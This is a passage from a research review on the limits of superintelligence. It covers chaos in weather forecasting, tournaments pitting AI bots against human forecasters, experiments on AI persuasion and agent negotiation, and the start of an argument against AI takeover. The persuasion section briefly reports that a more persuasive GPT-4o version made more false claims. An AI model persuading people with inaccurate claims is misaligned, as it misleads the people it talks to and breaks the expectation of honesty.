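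The atmosphere may be even harder to predict than that. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors about small features grow faster than errors about large ones. A mistake about a single cloud can double within hours, while a mistake about a whole storm system takes days. So each finer level of detail that forecasters measure extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, all of them together can never add more than ten days. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it would set a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone could forecast, even with almost perfect instruments.

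### Hindcasts that stay accurate for a month

Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran GraphCast from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at a moment in 2020 and compared its forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process hundreds of times.

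This worked for all 732 starting times they tried. After ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than without the changes. They optimised a smaller set of 61 hindcasts (forecasts of past weather) over 32 days, and some skill remained after 33 days. By the threshold forecasters usually apply, these hindcasts were useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. Similarly, someone who watches a pinball make 12 bounces can work out where it started almost to the width of an atom, since any other starting point would have led somewhere else. But they can only do this after the bounces have happened, which is too late to predict them.

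Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and claim only that such starting conditions exist. That would still be an important discovery. If small-scale errors ruin every forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should work for a month in a model that leaves out small scales, as GraphCast does, unless the changes to those conditions were making up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting conditions to another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, they reduced its error by at most 21%, on day four, when the reduction for GraphCast was 62%.

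They have since become less confident. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Either change could make the forecast fit, so you can't tell from a good fit whether the starting conditions or the model had been wrong.

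Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu's forecast. Under this rule, the new starting conditions reduced errors by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu, compared with 79% and 14% without it. Most of the original improvement was therefore probably specific to GraphCast. Even the improvement that both models share may not be real, because both learned from the same reconstruction of past weather and may have picked up its mistakes. They now say they are unsure that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, since they can't tell how much of the improvement is real correction and how much is overfitting.

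### How leaving out detail improves forecasts

AI weather models rival the best physics-based ones, yet they lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales, as they should, but that the smallest errors did not grow rapidly at first. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the models are accurate and lack the butterfly effect for the same reason, which is that their training data leave out fast, small-scale events. The models therefore learn the average effect of clouds and gusts on large-scale weather, but not the details through which errors grow.

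Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained identical neural networks on different amounts of detail from a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks trained on the full detail behaved much more like the real system, including the rapid growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals.

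They found a similar pattern in Pangu, which comes in four versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days.

The number of passes could also explain the result of this comparison. A model makes a long forecast by feeding its output back in as the next input, and every pass adds some error. The 24-hour version needs 9 passes to cover nine days, while the 1-hour version needs 48 to cover two. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) explains that the European weather centre ECMWF chose 24-hour steps for its new six-week AI model partly to limit this build-up. But in the miniature atmosphere, networks that took the shortest steps and were not given the fast variables still lacked the butterfly effect, so extra passes alone don't produce it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour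 version of Pangu has the true butterfly effect, because its training data still leave out a great deal.

Their most surprising result is that an AI model trained to predict earlier weather from later weather was useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a similar forecasting model. With the full equations of physics, predicting backwards should be practically impossible, for much the same reason that nobody can unstir milk from coffee. The AI models must therefore have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

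Researchers disagree about what this means for the two-week limit. In their earlier paper, Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may barely affect large-scale weather, in which case the AI models correctly ignore them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the rapid error growth is real but doesn't show up in the training data, though they also call for re-examining theories of predictability. The exact limit is unsettled, but no forecast made in advance has yet successfully predicted a particular day's weather much beyond two weeks.

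### What remains predictable

Averages can be predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can predict how a fair die will land, but the average of 1,000 rolls will almost certainly be between 3.3 and 3.7. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find such statistical patterns where people have missed them. They add that for some chaotic systems even the averages can't be predicted, because they drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

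Forecasts for two to six weeks ahead rely on averages. ECMWF's new model predicted on 29 November 2026 that Christmas week would be about 1°C warmer than normal across most of Europe. Snell describes this as a shift in likelihood rather than a precise forecast. It can help an energy company decide how much gas to buy, but it doesn't show whether Vienna will have snow on Christmas Eve.

Forecasts at this range have improved. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, reports that an AI system doubled the accuracy of ECMWF's physics-based model by correcting its errors. The doubling was from a low base, since these were the first forecasts for this period to beat assuming average weather for the time of year. Dong and Mengaldo's (2026) model, *S2S-JEPA*, ignores fine detail and predicts only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It is about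 as good as ECMWF's physics-based forecasts overall, and better on several measures in weeks five and six.

Judah Cohen, one of the researchers behind the error-correcting system, told Winn that the two-week limit may have discouraged people from trying longer forecasts. He thinks the atmosphere tends to fall into the same few patterns, and that one often leads to another. The two-week limit applies to forecasts of each day's weather and doesn't rule out predicting those patterns further ahead.

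Small gains within the two-week limit can also matter a great deal. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's AI forecasts can give an extra day of warning before a cyclone, which may be enough to evacuate a town.

### Replies to the chaos argument

Heninger and Johnson claim only that superintelligence has low ceilings on some tasks. Other people have drawn a bolder conclusion, roughly as follows:

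1. Achieving goals in the world requires predicting it.
2. Much of the world is chaotic, so nobody can predict it for long.
3. Even a superintelligence therefore couldn't do much more than people can.

One reply is that this argument would also rule out human success. People have farmed, crossed oceans and landed on the moon by finding the parts of the world that are predictable, although these activities depend on weather or other chaotic systems. A visitor who knew about chaos but had never met people might conclude that no animal could do these things. To reach its third step, the argument must also assume that people have already found nearly all the predictable parts.

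Nobody has shown that people have run out of regularities to find, and the history of weather forecasting is evidence against it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks use a better method, for which about 40 years of records have been enough. Anyone arguing that the regularities have run out also has to allow for the progress that human scientists will presumably keep making. But these successes don't show how much regularity is left, and the known limits on weather prediction leave room to extend forecasts by several days, not several months.

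A further reply is that people and machines can often control or avoid what they can't predict. Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, and keep it away from the disks as much as possible. Heninger takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill, since the players have to avoid part of the table. But the limit on predicting bounces doesn't limit how many points they can score.

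A machine might even be able to control the ball as it bounces off the disks. Suppose that a camera can locate the ball to within 0.1 millimetres and that magnets can nudge it after each bounce. Without nudges, the error grows to more than 6 cm in four bounces. If the machine measures again and corrects the path after every bounce, the error grows only fivefold, to 0.5 millimetres, before the next correction. The machine could keep the ball bouncing for hours, although it could never predict 12 bounces in advance. Chaos also lets the machine steer with small nudges, because their effects grow with each bounce. Shifting the ball by about three thousandths of a millimetre now moves its path by a centimetre five bounces later.

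Engineers already control unstable systems in this way. A rocket rising on its exhaust would tip over within seconds if its computers did not keep adjusting the direction of thrust. Some unstable systems can even be stabilized without measuring them. A pendulum will stay upside down despite small disturbances if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

Controlling a chaotic system requires sensing it and acting on it faster than errors grow, and predicting it correctly from one correction to the next. Without those corrections, the system soon departs from its intended course. Nobody can yet measure and push the atmosphere precisely enough to steer a storm. People instead cope with bad weather through sea walls, irrigation and stores of food, which work without anyone knowing when it will come. A superintelligence could look for more plans of this kind, and asking it for them would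 be more useful than asking it to predict next year's weather.

These replies don't change the conclusion about passive prediction. If a system is chaotic and nobody is steering it, a superintelligence won't be able to predict its exact course much further ahead than people can with the same instruments, and better instruments will extend the forecast only slowly. For example, it won't be able to say which days it will rain in London next summer. Any plan that relies on such a prediction will fail, even if a superintelligence made it.

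A superintelligence could know and do far more than people without knowing everything. Chaos limits a plan only where the plan needs a long-range prediction that can't be corrected along the way. Launching a probe on a ten-year flight requires predicting the planets' positions, which change regularly enough for that. Sailing a ship across the Atlantic requires only a few days' warning of bad weather at a time, since the captain can change course. Evidence from politics and economics is needed to tell whether an election or an economy is more like the planets or the weather, because the answer does not follow from the mathematics of chaos.

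## Forecasting world events

The best evidence on how predictable politics and economics are comes from forecasting tournaments, where people and AI systems give probabilities for events such as elections and are compared on accuracy once the outcomes are known. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and these tournaments can test that prediction.

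"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people's main handicap is that they are slow, which decides chess games but hardly matters for forecasting an election. It also argues that most of the error left in a good political forecast can't be removed, because it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the limit this sets on accuracy.

Ren and Khoja (2025) disagreed, giving a 60% chance in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at forecasting world events by the end of November 2026.

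### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens;
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

Suppose that the available information gives an event a probability *p*, and a forecaster says *f*. The forecaster's expected score is

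*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is irreducible error, and (*f* − *p*)² is the forecaster's mistake. If *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22. Better reasoning can reduce only the second term. Nobody can observe *p* for an election that happens once, so we can't tell from a score how much of it was avoidable. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how well anyone can predict social events but says that we don't yet know what it is.

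Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction is imprecise about small human failings such as poor calibration. A badly calibrated forecaster might give an 80% chance to events that happen 75% of the time. Under the scoring formula, this mistake adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the score. A machine that corrected only this mistake would beat people, but few would call the improvement meaningful.

### Bots against professionals

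The forecasting website Metaculus tests AI bots against professional forecasters on the same questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus then formed one team from the professionals and another from the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

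Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals had put at 70%.

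| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals clearly won three of the first four tournaments, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. Most of the gap then disappeared within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the remaining difference is not statistically significant, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance too.

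The best individual professionals still outperform the best bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer, when the best bot outscored the other six. Adding more bots to a team doesn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

### ForecastBench

A second test, ForecastBench, produced a similar result in July 2026. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

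ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and AI had matched the superforecasters on these by May. Others come from prediction platforms and often need judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

This evidence is weaker than the Metaculus results because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute has to use statistical extrapolation to compare their old answers with the machines' new ones, and it acknowledges that this method gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

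Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, also points out in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. It suspects that the machines copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current betting price for questions from prediction platforms, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

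The company also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted American interest rate decisions no better than the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters gave a cut in September 2025 a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but if the market's figure was 92%, its Brier score was only 0.0064 worse than theirs. One meeting is also too little evidence to judge whether such confidence is justified.

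Copying the market price seems to explain part of the tie on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August. At least 442 had done worse than the price they saw, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If both get most of their accuracy from the same price, they will finish close together no matter how much more accurate a forecast could be.

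Ren and Khoja's deadline has passed. Their test required AI to beat either superforecasters working without AI or the leading forecasting platforms, and results from Metaculus and ForecastBench have not shown that it can. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far.

### What a tie shows about the ceiling

A tie between machines and people in 2026 fits two views. People may already forecast nearly as accurately as possible, in which case machines should catch up and then stop improving. Or machines may eventually do far better than people and are only now reaching their level. The bots' scores in later tournaments should stay near zero if the first view is right and become clearly positive if the second is.

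This may take a while to find out. In the spring tournament, the bots answered 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval around their score still ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much noise, it would take at least 320 questions, more than three tournaments' worth, to distinguish a 2-point lead from chance.

The professionals and the bots gave different forecasts, which is some evidence that neither team was as accurate as possible. Two forecasters who made perfect use of the same information would always agree. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. If two equally accurate forecasters disagree by *d*, the average of their forecasts has a Brier score (*d*/2)² lower than the average of their scores. For a typical disagreement of 12 percentage points, that is 0.0036. So there must be some room for improvement,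 though this argument establishes only a little.

The bots also have weaknesses that look fixable. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville reports that AI systems can't open some web pages that people can, and that they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident. If they tie with professionals despite these weaknesses, they should do better than professionals once somebody fixes them. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind.

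De Neufville also questions Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed hardly matters. He says an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He argues that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas a machine can just do the analysis. This is a good reason to expect gains on questions where the relevant facts are public but tedious to collect, though not on questions where nobody has the facts.

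### The case for little headroom

The main statistical evidence that forecasters soon hit a limit comes from sport and cinema. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, with very simple formulas. They used over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. For football, their formula for the home team's chance of winning was

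0.58 + (*A* − *B*)/2,

where 0.58 is how often home teams win, and *A* and *B* are the shares of their last 16 games that the home team and the visitors won. A home team that had won 12 of its last 16 games would have a 70.5% chance against visitors that had won eight.

This formula ignores injuries, weather, tactics and everything else that gamblers study. Yet its typical error in predicting the final points margin was 13.7 points, only 3% more than the Las Vegas betting market's 13.3. For films, a formula based on just the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches predicted opening revenue almost as well as a market did. The market was typically wrong by a factor of 1.9 and the formula by a factor of 2.0, which makes the market's error 6% smaller on a logarithmic scale.

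Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information soon stops helping and that prediction may have "rather severe limits". If thousands of people betting money can barely beat a one-line formula, a superintelligence might not beat it by much either.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that sport is a misleading example because leagues work hard to make it unpredictable. For instance, they cap team spending on players so that no team gets too strong. Even a forecaster who didn't know which teams were playing would typically miss the margin by only 14.5 points. Knowing the teams' records reduces that error by 0.8 points, and using the market's forecast reduces it by another 0.4. The market's advantage is small compared with the total error but half as large as the benefit of knowing the teams' records.

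Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They repeated the comparison using only games between a winning team and a losing one, and the Las Vegas market's typical error was still only slightly smaller than the formula's, at 13.2 points against 13.5. Alexander isn't convinced, because geopolitical questions are clearly easier to forecast than sport. Football markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while the Metaculus professionals beat it by 0.13.

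These figures show that the limit in football doesn't apply to politics, but they are little help in estimating how much political forecasting could still improve. Part of the 0.13 comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, on which anybody can score close to zero. The professionals still have an average score of about 0.12, which could be due mostly to chance or mostly to mistakes. The 2010 results have the same weakness, since they compare markets with formulas rather than with the best possible forecast.

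Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, gives other reasons to expect firm limits. His *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) argues that politics is harder to predict than the weather, which is already chaotic. Governments react to one another's moves, while the weather doesn't react to how people prepare for it. Forecasters also lack important data. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without flying spy planes over Cuba, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union hadn't placed offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done anything like that before.

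Secrecy and reactions of this kind limit how accurate any forecaster can be, but another of Brenner's examples suggests that people can fall far short of that limit. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. A less stubborn reasoner with the same evidence could have done much better. Brenner replies that AI can't open closed minds. That is true, and it limits how much good a forecast can do, but the forecast can still be accurate.

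### Three estimates of the best possible forecaster

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. To estimate by how much, he uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professionals 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, an especially successful forecasting team, scores 40 to 50. He then assumes that AI's further gain would match the gain in each of three other cases. The last column shows the average probability that the resulting forecaster would give to an event that the market puts at 50% and that does happen.

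| How far the best AI ends up ahead of the best people | Score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As far as markets were ahead of simple formulas in 2010 | 56 | 54% |
| As far as Samotsvety is ahead of ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| As far as perfect chess is ahead of top human play (about three pawns) | 85 | 62% |

An average of 54% sounds useless, but it doesn't mean that the forecaster says 54% every time. Suppose it says 64% on half of the questions and 36% on the other half, and is well calibrated. Events it puts at 64% happen more often, so they make up 64% of the events that happen. Its average confidence in those events is

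0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54.

Similarly, an average of 56% could come from a forecaster that gives probabilities of 67% or 33%, and an average of 62% from one that gives about 75% or 25%. Even the weakest of these forecasters would pick the right side 64% of the time on questions where the market could do no better than chance.

The comparisons with markets and with Samotsvety both assume that AI will make one more advance as large as one people have already made. Neither implies that progress would then stop, so they are better guesses at the next advance than at the limit of forecasting ability. The market comparison also relies on sport and films, although Alexander himself argues that sport is unusually hard to predict.

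The estimate from the Samotsvety comparison depends heavily on how good that team is. The 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer of his essay suggested that 40 would be more realistic. With 40, the team's lead over ordinary professionals shrinks from 15 points to 5, and the estimate falls from 65 to 45. The chess estimate multiplies the same lead by three, so it would fall from 85 to about 55.

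The chess comparison is also imperfect because a chess position contains all the information a player needs, so the whole gap between people and perfect play comes from reasoning. In politics, part of the gap between professionals and certainty comes from facts that nobody has. But political forecasters may wait months for each result, while chess players get quick feedback from thousands of games, so the forecasters could be further from their best.

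Alexander acknowledges that the scale isn't linear and that he guessed some of its reference points, partly with AI's help. The estimates make moderate headroom plausible, but they can't rule out much less or much more.

They also average over very different questions. Alexander suspects that a genius who really understood AI and economics could predict almost perfectly whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, since the answer also depends on laws that nobody has written yet. But he is probably right that understanding would help more on that question than on a close football match.

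### What a better forecast is worth

A better forecast is valuable only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a strike would cost a company $1 million unless it pays for a backup supplier, and the market forecast is a 50% chance of a strike. If the backup costs $400,000, the company should buy it. Now suppose a better forecaster gives a 64% chance half the time and a 36% chance the other half. The company can skip the backup at 36%, when its expected loss is only $360,000, which lowers its average cost to $380,000, a saving of 5%. If the forecasts are 75% and 25% instead, the average cost is $325,000, a saving of almost a fifth. But if the backup costs only $200,000, the company should buy it under any of these forecasts, so the better ones save it no money.

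Goel and colleagues doubt that an improvement of a few per cent matters much in politics or business, where big decisions are rare and depend on many other uncertainties. They accept that it can matter a great deal in betting and trading, where small advantages accumulate. Someone who makes even-money bets, wins 64% of them and stakes 28% of their money each time will typically have about 53 times as much after 100 bets.

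Some companies say that their AI systems already make such profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that one founder said he had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, though he grants that luck could explain the stock market result. The Kalshi profit is possible in theory, since it would take about 280 successive bets like those above, with enough people willing to take the other side. Still, these are the companies' own claims, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it. A profit also shows only that the system did better than the people it bet against, who may not have been trained forecasters.

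Most decisions require more than a single probability. De Neufville points out that people also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. Asking a human team about every alternative is slow and expensive. When Alexander asked an AI system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, it took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%, within the 5–10% range that a human superforecaster gave. At that price, a health minister could ask how the number would change under each of twenty policies. However, it would be hard to tell whether the answers were good, because the government would adopt only a few of the policies and nobody would see what the others would have done.

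## Persuasion, negotiation and leadership

Success in persuasion, negotiation and leadership depends on what other people choose to do, and they may refuse, stop listening or change their own plans in response. Winning an election, unlike predicting its result, requires voters' cooperation. This dependence on others limits what any intelligence can achieve, and in some games mathematicians can prove exactly where the limit is.

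### An opponent nobody can beat

In rock, paper, scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the third. Suppose that a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and that a person rolls a die to pick each move with probability 1/3. Whatever the opponent plays, its expected score is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 0 = 0.

Switching between moves doesn't help, because each move has an expected payoff of zero. A superintelligence that had studied all of the person's past games would do no better on average than a child, as long as it couldn't see or influence the die.

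In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved a similar result for every two-player game that has a finite number of strategies and in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent.

This guarantee protects people less than it seems to. They first have to find the strategy, which is easy in rock, paper, scissors, but nobody has found it for chess. They also have to follow it, and people who try to be random without a die tend to fall into patterns. If someone plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who notices can always play paper. The opponent will then win 40% of games and lose 30%, and so have about 100 more wins than losses after 1,000 games.

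In most dealings, both sides can gain. Suppose the owner of a bicycle would accept anything over $40 and a buyer would pay up to $80. A sale at any price in between makes them better off by $40 in total. The buyer can avoid any loss by refusing every offer, but then gets none of that $40. A superb negotiator might sell the bicycle for $79, and the buyer would still be right to accept. To get more than $80, the negotiator would have to change the buyer's mind about what the bicycle is worth.

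### How well machines change minds

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debated for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents also received personal details about the participant they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation.

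When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that people moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the details, GPT-4's lead was small enough that it could have been chance.

*Author Correction*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), fixed a calculation error, and the difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with and without personal details is no longer statistically significant. The result is therefore weaker evidence that machines persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. A much larger experiment also found little benefit from tailoring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models about political issues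 and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Personal information added only 0.43 points to the models' effect. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

That experiment had no human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) included expert ones in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

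| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind.

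The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the restrictions, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come from speed and breadth of knowledge, and there is no sign that it understood people better than a champion debater does.

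Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

The format also favoured the AI. The debaters couldn't paste in prepared text and had to type every argument during the conversation, and canvassers usually work face to face. The persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, so an AI may not have the same lead over a friend or a family doctor.

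### How long the effect lasts and what people do

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36–42% of it remained after a month. In the later experiment, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Changing people's stated opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective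 of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed.

AI also did better than professional canvassers at raising money. Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years each tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

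All these people were paid to take part. A campaign would have to find voters willing to argue with a machine for ten minutes or more, and cleverer arguments can't persuade someone who has left the conversation.

### Whether stronger models persuade more

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. At that rate, adding another ten points would take about two million times as much. An earlier paper, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, reports a similar result for short written messages.

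Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size still differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The more persuasive version also made more false claims.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how persuasive it is. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's models were the most persuasive in both generations they tested. xAI's Grok 4 came last overall, although it had scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a very hard academic exam. In one experiment, the chatbots raised support for a policy on immigrants' tuition fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video, but the video lasted a minute at most and could not answer questions.

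### What a better negotiator is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents haggled over real possessions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then made 186 deals without consulting them. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total and included the purchase of a snowboard identical to one the buyer already had.

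The company also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, as their representative. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was 12–13% of the average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

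The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger agent rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. A superintelligence that bargained slightly better than everyone else might therefore meet little resistance.

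Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. By contrast, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth was crucial to success in a large competition between AI negotiators, though dominant agents claimed a larger share when they did reach a deal.

*Project Deal* compared one machine with another, but *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also tested people, in a game where players trade chips and researchers can calculate the greatest possible total gain. People and GPT-4o did about equally well, capturing 54–69% of it. A much simpler program that used Bayesian statistics and had no social skill captured 74–80%. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) attributes people's missed gains in this game to cautious offers and a preference for fair-looking swaps of one chip for one.

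Language models waste some of the gain differently, by taking too long to agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examined 9,840 negotiations between models over supplies. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of them but took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and lost 21–34% of the possible gain through the delay. Who got the larger share depended mostly on how patient the agents were instructed to be, which an owner can set without a better model.

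### The case for a human chief executive

Running a company involves both persuasion and bargaining, along with deciding what to aim for. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from 2022, imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AI in every job. They expect the first firm to hold its own, even if the AI is far more intelligent than any person. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

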